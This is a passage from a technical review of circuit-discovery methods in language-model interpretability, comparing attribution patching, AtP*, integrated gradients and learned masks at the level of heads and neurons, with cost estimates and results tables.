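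They also found signs that some jobs are spread across layers. To reach the same error, a sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer. If jobs do extend across layers, even a whole attention layer may be too small a unit for some of them.

A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The overall statistics make such cases likely, but nobody can yet identify and analyse one.

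*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a clearer example of heads that divide up work without being hard to interpret. It examines several heads that attend to the previous token and finds that the parts of the residual stream they read overlap about as little as random parts would. Since each head can read only a small part of the stream, several together can move more information than one could. A search might discard one of these heads as redundant because its attention pattern matches another's, and so lose the information it carries.

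*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains why individual heads might not correspond to individual calculations. The heads' outputs are added together, so a task constrains only their sum, and the work can be divided among the heads in many ways. In small transformers trained on several independent calculations, some heads specialised in one calculation, some combined to perform one, and some contributed to several. The division depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

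### Splitting attention into smaller units

He et al. tried to find better units with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). They trained a much wider attention layer to predict the original layer's output from the same inputs. Each small head in the new layer can write in only one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each token.

| | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Lorsa heads active per token |
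|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

Many of these small heads have recognisable functions. In Pythia-160M, the researchers found versions of induction heads, name movers and successor heads. One small head performs induction only for the word "you", and two of the original heads contribute to it almost equally. About a quarter of the small heads combine contributions from several original heads, which is further indirect evidence of attention superposition.

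In Llama, some small heads specialise in arithmetic. For "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Each head is simple to describe, and only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues also used a language model to score how well short explanations fitted Lorsa's small heads and the features of sparse autoencoders of the same size. Lorsa's heads scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and tied in 15, so by this measure they are about as interpretable as the autoencoder features.

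Lorsa's new layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals, and most of their small heads are inactive. The heads also aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share their query and key matrices. Giving each head its own simple rule for where to attend made the new layers much worse at imitating the originals. Lorsa therefore simplifies what attention copies much more than it simplifies the computation that determines where to attend.

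Luger and colleagues also object that copying can involve many directions, so a method that allows only one direction per unit will break a general copying operation into many pieces. The examples from He and colleagues include separate small heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. These heads might do different jobs, or each might do part of the same job.

### Several jobs or one general operation?

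The evidence against using whole heads as units is ambiguous in the same way. A head that matters to many tasks may do something unrelated in each, or it may perform one general operation that all of them need. For example, a head that copies whichever item is relevant could help with quizzes, dialogue and sentiment labels without being polysemantic.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found four heads that mattered to three sequence tasks, including continuing lists of numerals and lists of number words. Ablating any one of the four lowered performance by more than 20% on every task. Since the tasks are so similar, a shared operation is the natural explanation. That explanation is less obvious for Li and Subramani's finding that the same heads and MLP blocks mattered to nearly every task they tested.

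Luger and colleagues studied a possible general-purpose head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified it as the head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, it also helps the model repeat other things from earlier in the context. Different features are active in each case, so a list of features would make the head look polysemantic. But the head's key matrix maps many of these features to similar vectors, even though they are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. They all seem to function as signs that a token is relevant. By contrast, in the line-width head's year-joining behaviour, the features that the matrices map close together are all about years.

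The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, though they examined only a handful of examples. If they are right, Kissane and colleagues' estimate that 90% of heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic could be too high, because a person reading ten features might mistake varied uses of one operation for unrelated jobs.

To confirm that a head is polysemantic, Luger and colleagues propose replacing it with several heads that each perform one behaviour and checking that together they reproduce its output. Success would be strong evidence that the line-width head is polysemantic, but it wouldn't by itself rule out a single general operation, since one could also split a general copying head into a part for quizzes and a part for dialogue.

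A second test is to write down the supposed general rule and see whether it predicts the head's behaviour on new text, which has to be varied. Another Haiku head was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. But on ordinary text, many of its strongest responses didn't clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

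A more direct test would be to swap queries between tasks. An experimenter could take the answer-selection head's query vector from a multiple-choice question and insert it into a prompt about sentiment. The head should still attend to the relevant label if it performs one general operation, but not if it has a separate mechanism for each task.

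## How much larger does the search become when neurons are the nodes?

A search over neurons has many more nodes than a search over heads. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. How much this slows the search depends on whether it tests nodes or edges and whether it measures or estimates each effect.

### Counting nodes and edges

A neuron can have an edge to any neuron in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, and each pair of layers contains 3,072 × 3,072 pairs of neurons:

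66 × 3,072² ≈ 623 million

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, which makes 496 pairs of layers:

496 × 14,336² ≈ 102 billion

Llama has about 12 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small but 164 times as many pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

For comparison, the GPT-2 graph that Conmy and colleagues searched with ACDC has 32,923 edges. Of these, 31,320 run into the heads' three inputs, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the output, and 432 connect each head's inputs to its own output. Replacing the 12 MLPs with neurons gives about 19,000 times as many edges. Edges between neurons and heads would add only about 10 million.

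Treating each token position separately makes both counts larger still. The table uses a prompt of 15 tokens.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 623 million | 102 billion |
| Neurons, counted at each of 15 positions | 552,960 | 6.9 million |
| Pairs at the same position, over 15 positions | 9.3 billion | 1.5 trillion |

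The last row counts only pairs of neurons at the same position, which covers all direct edges because an MLP takes input only from its own position. If the search also counts influence that attention carries from earlier tokens to later ones, there are 120 combinations of positions instead of 15, and GPT-2 small has about 75 billion pairs. Long prompts also make the node count very large. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

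Merging the positions saves time but loses information. Conmy and colleagues merged them when they searched for a circuit that completes Python documentation. Earlier manual work had found that one head in that circuit does two different jobs at two different positions, and ACDC's output couldn't show this.

### One forward pass per test

The most direct way to measure a node's effect is to apply resample ablation to that node alone, which many papers call activation patching. This requires a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each node.

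ACDC applies the same test to edges. It works backwards from the output, overwriting one incoming edge at a time. It deletes the edge if this moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold. This takes a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. One of Conmy and colleagues' IOI searches took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, using a smaller graph that didn't separate each head's three inputs. Some searches that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours.

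At 100 forward passes a second, patching every neuron in GPT-2 small once would take about six minutes, but testing every pair of neurons would take 72 days. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same tests would take 76 minutes and 32 years, and that speed is generous for a larger model. These figures are for one pair of prompts with the token positions merged, and researchers usually average over many prompts. Testing neurons one by one is therefore feasible for short prompts, but testing all the edges between them is not. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on individual neurons only in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where it recovered the correct circuit.

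Testing neurons in groups can save many passes. If only one of Llama's 458,752 neurons mattered, an experimenter could patch a third of them at a time, keep the third that had an effect, and divide it again. This would find the neuron in about 36 passes. But the method relies on a group's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects. If a group contains one neuron that raises the metric and another that lowers it by the same amount, the group looks unimportant.

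### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Let f(v) be the metric when a neuron has the value v, with the original prompt as input. The neuron's value is v₀ on the original prompt and v₁ on the altered one, so its true effect is f(v₁) − f(v₀). A Taylor series expresses f(v₁) in terms of the behaviour of f near v₀:

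f(v₁) = f(v₀) + (v₁ − v₀) f′(v₀) + ½ (v₁ − v₀)² f″(v₀) + …

If we keep only the first-order term, we get the attribution score:

f(v₁) − f(v₀) ≈ (v₁ − v₀) f′(v₀)

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 7 on the original prompt and 4 on the altered one, and the logit difference rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of patching is (4 − 7) × 0.2, or −0.6. For a head, whose output is a vector, the multiplication becomes a dot product.

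One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives v₀ and v₁ for every node. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives f′(v₀) for every node. The method therefore takes three passes per pair of prompts, whether the graph has 144 nodes or 458,752.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to edges between heads and MLPs. They compared the results with circuits people had found by hand. Their method did better than ACDC on two of three tasks and slightly worse than one version of it on the third. They say the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but at one pass per edge it grows with the square of the number of nodes.

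The scores were not very accurate. On the Python documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be too large when the true effects were large. Such scores can still be good enough for a search that only needs to separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the remaining edges improved the circuit, so they recommend using the two methods in that order.

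Attribution patching can use the logit difference as its metric, but not the KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues recommended. The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. Before any patching, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give every node a score of zero.

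### Averaging the gradient along a path

Attribution patching uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between the two values instead. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

f(v₁) − f(v₀) = (v₁ − v₀) ∫₀¹ f′(v₀ + α(v₁ − v₀)) dα

This is exact when the experimenter changes a single node and leaves everything upstream unchanged. In practice, an average over a few values of α replaces the integral. Using only α = 0 gives attribution patching.

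The difference is largest where a function flattens out, as an attention weight does because it can't rise above 1, however high its score. When only one key changes, the weight follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. For example, the score might be 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one.

| Method | Estimated fall in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| True change | 0.88 |
| Attribution patching (slope at the original score) | 0.02 |
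| Integrated gradients (ten slopes along the path) | 0.83 |

The curve is almost flat at 6, so attribution patching misses nearly the whole effect. Ten steps recover most of it.

Moving each node separately would again require one set of passes per node, so practical versions use the same steps for all nodes. Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to Syed and colleagues' method to find more faithful circuits, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Their version moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients at every node along the way. Arora and colleagues point out that this multiplies the average gradient by a node's total change, even though the node may change faster in some steps than in others. Conductance, an older method, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the node's change in that step. Arora and colleagues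 used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and one for RelP, a different gradient-based score.

### Two ways to miss an important node

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to score nodes, then patch the highest-scoring ones to measure their true effects. This second step identifies unimportant nodes that scored too high, but it misses important nodes that scored too low because it never tests them. The researchers found two common causes of such misses and corrected both in an improved method, AtP\*.

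To handle the first cause, saturated attention, AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly when an experimenter patches a query or key, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example above, it would use the true fall of 0.88 instead of 0.02. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Neuron nodes don't need this correction, because researchers measure a neuron after its nonlinearity, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that step. The problem returns when the search scores edges that lead into neurons. A neuron that is inactive on the original prompt may have almost no gradient even if a change upstream would activate it. The solution is again to recompute the neuron's activation.

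The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* deals with this through a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and combines the results:

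score = [1/(L − 1)] Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

In a model with L = 12 layers, blocking the later layer in our example leaves an estimate of 1.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 0.1. This usually won't match the true effect exactly, but the neuron no longer looks negligible. The method requires L backward passes instead of one, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation.

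### Tests on neuron nodes

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a node. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the altered prompt asked about Beijing. Pythia-12B has 737,280 neurons and the prompt has seven tokens, which gives about 5 million nodes. The researchers measured compute by counting all the forward passes needed to find the most important nodes and confirm their effects.

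Attribution patching needed the least compute overall, ahead of random-order patching and several forms of group testing. It still missed a few important neurons, so finding all the top nodes could require checking many unimportant ones first. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses. Three of these misses stood out on the Barcelona prompt. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

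The misses were a small minority. The estimates were only somewhat less useful when the researchers used two unrelated pieces of text instead of matched prompts. They then used 100 pairs of prompts that tested whether the model chose "a" or "an". Averaging over these prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompt. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* on a single pair of prompts and ordinary attribution patching on a larger set.

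They evaluated how well the methods ranked nodes but did not report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. Their results therefore support using attribution scores to choose neurons, but not treating a score as the size of a neuron's effect. They also patched random subsets of the nodes outside the top 1,024 to get an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any node they had missed.

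### Choosing neurons before edges

Edges remain expensive even with attribution patching. The score for an edge from neuron a to neuron b is a dot product:

score(a → b) = Δrₐ · g_b

Δrₐ is the change in what a writes to the residual stream, and g_b is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream, counting only the path through b. The same three passes provide both vectors for every neuron, but the computer still has to multiply them for every pair. In Llama 3.1 8B the vectors have 4,096 entries, so scoring all 102 billion pairs takes about 420 trillion multiplications per token position, roughly 50,000 times as many as a forward pass. Multiplying the model's weight matrices in advance removes most of this work, but the products take a lot of memory. At two bytes each, even the scores for a single position would fill about 204 gigabytes.

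Arora and colleagues avoid this by choosing nodes first. They score every neuron, keep the top 1,000, and score edges only among those:

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

This is about 1/200,000 of 102 billion. The true number is slightly lower because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the top 1,000 nodes may include fewer than 1,000 different neurons.

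The first step can discard a neuron that has strong edges but a weak total effect. If a neuron raises the metric through one path and lowers it equally through another, its node score is zero even though both edges matter. An edge search would find these edges, but only if the first step keeps the neuron. Averaging over prompts can also hide a neuron that matters for only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues saw this in some IOI nodes that responded to one particular name.

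Redundant neurons are harder to find. Conmy and colleagues give this example, in which x and y are each 0 or 1:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, removing one doesn't change the output, so even exact patching gives each input a score of zero. Removing both changes the output to 0. In a toy model, ACDC found one of the two inputs, because it deleted the first and then had to keep the second. A method that ranked nodes by their gradients found neither.

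*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. It compares attribution patching, edge pruning (which learns a mask over the edges) and a combination of the two. All three discarded about 94% of the edges.

| Method | Time | Accuracy against the manual circuit | Logit difference |
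|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 seconds | 0.698 | 3.13 |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.772 | 3.48 |
| Attribution patching, then edge pruning | 1,579 seconds | 0.759 | 3.42 |

Attribution patching alone lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where later heads attend, so their own scores are low. The combined method kept them because its first step discarded only the edges with very low scores. This result comes from one task with large components, but the same risk applies to neurons, since a function may be spread over many neurons with small individual effects. Keeping more neurons reduces the risk, but doubling the number kept roughly quadruples the number of candidate edges.

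### Computing a circuit and reading it

A fast search can still return a circuit that is too large to read in practice. ACDC's circuit for the greater-than task had 68 edges, few enough for a person to examine each one. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed on the order of 100,000 edges among their selected neurons to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8. At ten seconds per edge, reading them would take about 280 hours.

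The time it takes to read a circuit depends on how many components the search keeps, regardless of how many it considered. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B has only 18 neurons and one head, although the model has many thousands of neurons. Scores that take less compute make it possible to search billions of edges, but they make the resulting circuit smaller only if they also identify the important parts more accurately. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group its neurons and to describe them automatically.

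## What happens when a search learns which neurons to keep?

Attribution patching scores each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that matter only in combination. Mask learning instead gives each node a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the node's normal activation gets through. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed.

Gradient scores miss both inputs of an OR gate. Mask learning keeps one input, because removing both would change the output, and drops the other, because training penalises every node kept.

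### How a mask is learned

The neurons of GPT-2 small have 2^36,864 possible subsets, far too many to try. Gradient descent can't choose among them directly, because a yes-or-no choice has no slope to follow. The usual solution is to keep or drop each neuron at random during training and learn the probability of keeping it.

Most of the methods below use the Hard Concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2017. Each node gets one trainable number, log α. At each training step, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the mask m:

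s = σ([log(u / (1 − u)) + log α] / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant, typically about 0.66. The second line stretches the range of s slightly beyond 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so m is often exactly 0 or 1. If log α is 0, m is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. If log α is 3, m is 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in only 1%.

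The mask then mixes the node's activation on the original prompt with its activation on an altered one:

activation = m × original + (1 − m) × altered

If a neuron has a value of 7 on the original prompt and 4 on the altered one, a mask of 0.5 sets it to 5.5. Some methods mix in zero instead of the altered value.

The training loss has two parts. The first measures how badly the masked model does, usually by how far its predictions are from the full model's. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the probability that each mask is above zero:

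P(m > 0) = σ(log α + 1.58)

The search keeps a neuron if removing it would raise the first part by more than it lowers the second. The researcher chooses a coefficient, λ, that sets the balance between the two, so the size of the circuit depends partly on that choice.

After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1. One common rule keeps a node if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero, which means log α is greater than −1.58. A node exactly at that threshold was fully on in only about 4% of training draws, but the final circuit would use its full activation. Researchers therefore have to test the circuit again after rounding. Rounding changes the circuit little if most masks are already close to 0 or 1.

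### From single weights to edges

Early versions of the method masked weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, learned one mask for every weight in a network. They masked weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. They made the masks binary because a fractional mask could rescale a weight and change what the network computes.

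In one experiment, a recurrent network trained to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, in separate weights. Researchers learned a mask for the first pair, then removed the weights it kept. Accuracy on the first pair fell to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied masks to BERT, an early transformer, to find subnetworks that could identify parts of speech, sentence structure and names. They compared masks on single weights, on whole columns of a weight matrix (which they call neurons) and on whole matrices.

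*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) moved the masks to the edges between heads and MLP blocks. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, its circuit matched ACDC's in faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. But because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, the program has to store all those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum. This takes a lot of memory even with a few hundred components, and masking every edge between neurons would take far more.

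### Masks from blocks down to neurons

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by masking nodes instead. In one training run, they learn masks for attention and MLP blocks, for heads, and for individual coordinates inside each block. If a block's final mask is 0, everything inside the block is off. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 masks, compared with more than 600 million if every pair of neurons in different layers had its own mask.

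The researchers tested three tasks: IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, the model should continue a prompt such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". They trained the masks on 150 to 200 prompts per task. Their loss includes the KL divergence from the full model and a second term that penalises the circuit unless the right answer beats the wrong one by a set margin.

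The table compares their circuits with those they obtained from Edge Pruning.

| | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks removed | 50.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Attention heads removed | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Coordinates inside heads removed | 84.6% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| MLP blocks removed | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Neurons removed | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| MLP output coordinates removed | 59.9% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
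| Accuracy (Edge Pruning) | 95.8% (95.2%) | 98.4% (98.8%) | 99.2% (97.0%) |
| KL divergence (Edge Pruning) | 0.466 (0.169) | 0.337 (0.070) | 0.048 (0.044) |

The circuits differ in which components they include and where. The IOI circuit has MLP blocks at the beginning, middle and end of the model. The pronoun circuit has only three MLP blocks, but has attention heads in ten of the twelve layers. The greater-than circuit has no components in layers 2 to 5 and only nine heads in total.

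The method is also fairly cheap, as Haider and colleagues report:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| Attribution patching on edges | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP (masks on weights and edges) | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The times for attribution patching and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues published for runs on an H100, while Haider and colleagues mainly used the slower A100. This difference would, if anything, make node masks look slower by comparison. Attribution patching used so much memory only because the program loaded the whole dataset as one batch.

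### What the percentages count

Removing 73.6% of the neurons still leaves 9,735 in the IOI circuit. Removing six of the twelve MLP blocks entirely accounts for 50 of the 73.6 percentage points, and the other six blocks keep 53% of their neurons. Neuron masks contributed more on greater-than, where the surviving blocks keep only 18% of their neurons. The pronoun and greater-than circuits are smaller, but each still has about 3,300 neurons, compared with 18 in the hand-studied agreement circuit in Pythia-1B.

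The paper also uses "neuron" for three different things. Its "neurons" in the MLP's second layer are MLP output coordinates, since there are 768 per block, the width of the residual stream. Its "attention neurons" are coordinates of the vectors inside heads. Neither set has a privileged basis, so which of these coordinates a search removes is partly arbitrary. About a third of the 55,465 masks are on these coordinates.

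This affects the paper's headline claim, that the method removes at least 59.8% more neurons than earlier methods. That number matches the gap for MLP output coordinates on IOI, where node masks removed 59.9% and DiscoGP removed 0.1%. For neurons in the strict sense, the smallest gap is 73.6 percentage points.

But the comparison favours node masks. Edge Pruning can switch off whole heads and MLP blocks as well as edges, but papers on edge methods don't normally report results for nodes. Haider and colleagues therefore count a node as removed only if the method has cut it off from the rest of the graph. An MLP block with one surviving connection counts as keeping all 3,072 of its neurons. Edge Pruning never tests individual neurons, so its score of 0% of neurons removed doesn't mean that its circuits need them all.

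The ranking changed when the researchers counted edges, assuming that all the nodes in their own circuits were connected. Edge Pruning removed more edges than node masks on IOI (94.8% against 93.7%) and pronouns (98.9% against 94.7%), but slightly fewer on greater-than.

Accuracy is a weak measure of faithfulness because it only requires the right answer to score higher than the wrong one. The node circuit's KL divergence from the full model is almost three times that of Edge Pruning's circuit on IOI and almost five times on pronouns. On IOI, the node circuit also has a logit difference of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning's. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small on their own IOI prompts. If the full model scores about the same on these prompts, the node circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The margin term might contribute to this,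 since it rewards getting the answer right whether or not the full model does.

The greater-than score has a similar weakness. It compares the probability of endings more than ten years after the start year with the probability of those more than ten years before it. Haider and colleagues chose this gap to stop a circuit from succeeding by always predicting a high number such as 99, but 99 still counts as correct for nearly every start year. The low KL divergence is better evidence that the circuit doesn't always predict the same number, because the full model's predictions change with the start year.

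### Larger models and repeated runs

Node masks use so little memory that Haider and colleagues could run them on Llama 3.1 8B with one 40 GB processor. They emphasise that the percentage removed stays high as models grow. The number of neurons that remain is the sum of their layer-by-layer counts.

| Model | All neurons | Kept for IOI | Kept for pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 9,735 (26%) | 3,291 (9%) |
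| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 83,706 (27%) | 20,213 (7%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 23,193 (18%) | 25,320 (19%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 93,803 (20%) | 87,728 (19%) |

The circuits include a similar share of the neurons in both Llama models, so the larger model's circuits have about four times as many neurons. Haider and colleagues suggest that larger models are more redundant and don't need denser circuits for each task. Even if so, a person reading the larger model's circuit has tens of thousands more neurons to examine. These counts aren't minimum sizes, because the researchers chose λ separately for each task and model.

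To check stability, they trained the masks for IOI on Llama 3.2 1B from five random starting points. The accuracy, the number of neurons kept in each layer and the choice of attention heads were highly consistent across the runs. This doesn't show that the runs kept the same neurons, since two runs could each keep 1,500 in a layer and share only some of them.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points and got almost the same sparsity and KL divergence every time. But any two of the resulting circuits usually shared only 50% to 70% of their combined set of edges. For circuits of equal size, about 67% to 82% of one circuit's edges also appear in the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that even circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful on the same task.

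Redundancy in the model would explain these differences, as in the OR gate, where the choice between the two inputs is arbitrary. A completeness test would help detect this redundancy, but Haider and colleagues don't report one.

### Masking weights and edges together

In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) present DiscoGP, which includes completeness in its training. It learns masks for the model's weights and for the edges between heads and MLP blocks. The loss has three terms: the circuit should give the full model's answer, the rest of the model should do no better than guessing, and the circuit should be small. The second term follows a completeness test that De Cao and colleagues (2022) used in their work on learned masks. On an OR gate, this term would favour keeping both inputs, since either one left outside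 the circuit could still produce the answer.

DiscoGP sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Yu and colleagues think a circuit is worth finding only if it can perform the task alone, and they call such a set of weights and edges a sheaf. On IOI, their circuit kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges and got every answer right. Without those weights and edges, the model scored 49.2%, about what guessing would score. ACDC's circuit scored 51.6% when Yu and colleagues set everything outside it to zero. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has since applied DiscoGP to speech models. Other researchers have learned masks on language models trained to have mostly zero weights.

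Yu and colleagues describe DiscoGP as working at the level of neurons, but removing most weights doesn't remove most neurons. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, so if a mask removes 98% of them, the neuron still has about 15 and stays active. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept every neuron in the model. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, found a similar pattern with larger components. Masks on weights alone removed 98% of the weights for IOI but kept 93.6% of the nodes.

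The two teams also disagree about what a circuit should reproduce. Haider and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 6.7 for DiscoGP on IOI, while Yu and colleagues reported 0.02. Much of the gap is probably because Yu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the candidate answers, whereas Haider and colleagues compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit for one task shouldn't have to match the model's other predictions. But a circuit that picks the right name and gets nearly every other probability wrong may work quite differently from the full model.

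### Does a mask find a mechanism or build one?

The most serious objection to mask learning is that it can build a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Researchers have found subnetworks in untrained networks that perform a task with their random weights unchanged, so choosing which parts to keep is a form of training. With 55,465 masks and 200 prompts, the search has plenty of freedom to build a new solution.

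Testing the circuit on new prompts is a necessary first check. It shows whether the masks have merely memorised their training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced separate training and test prompts because earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. Haider and colleagues also tested on new prompts. However, a newly built solution could also pass this test.

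Cao and colleagues therefore ran the same search on networks with random weights. If masking can also make a random network perform the task, success on the trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
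| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For sentence structure, the trained network scores far higher than the random ones, so the masks must be using something the layers learned. For parts of speech, the random networks still reach most of the trained network's score, partly because the word alone is often enough to identify its part of speech. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of the masked network, so the random networks' scores don't come from the masks alone.

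Haider and colleagues acknowledge the objection but report no test on a random network. They argue that their altered prompts guard against the problem. Setting a neuron to zero puts the model in an unusual state, which the masks might learn to exploit. An altered prompt instead supplies realistic activations that favour a different answer, so the circuit has to contain the parts that distinguish the two prompts.

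Suppose that on the greater-than task, neuron A raises the logits of year endings in the 90s by 2 and neuron B lowers them by 2, so their effects cancel in the full model.

| | Full model | Keep A, set B to zero | Keep A, take B from the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons behave the same on every prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Both neurons are inactive on the altered prompt | 0 | +2 | +2 |

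In the first row, zero ablation creates a circuit that always favours the 90s, a shortcut the full model doesn't use. Taking B's value from the altered prompt preserves the cancellation and prevents this. In the second row, both methods create an effect that doesn't exist in the full model. Altered prompts therefore rule out shortcuts that depend on removing a constant signal, but masks can still create shortcuts from signals that change between the two prompts.

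Yu and colleagues object to altered prompts for a different reason. They compared the vectors that pass along each edge on original and altered IOI prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated sentence lowered the average to 0.597. They conclude that parts outside the circuit may still supply a lot of information about the task. But the two IOI prompts are nearly identical except for the names, so their vectors should be similar, and the small difference may contain exactly the information that determines the answer. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can work alone, while altered prompts test whether it contains what distinguishes one answer from another, and a circuit can pass either test without passing the other.

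Other checks compare the circuit with the full model more directly. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the sizes of the two effects had a nearly linear relationship. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not to the model, perhaps because the model had backups that the circuit lacked. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. Both results are evidence that learned masks can find real mechanisms, but both concern edges between large components.

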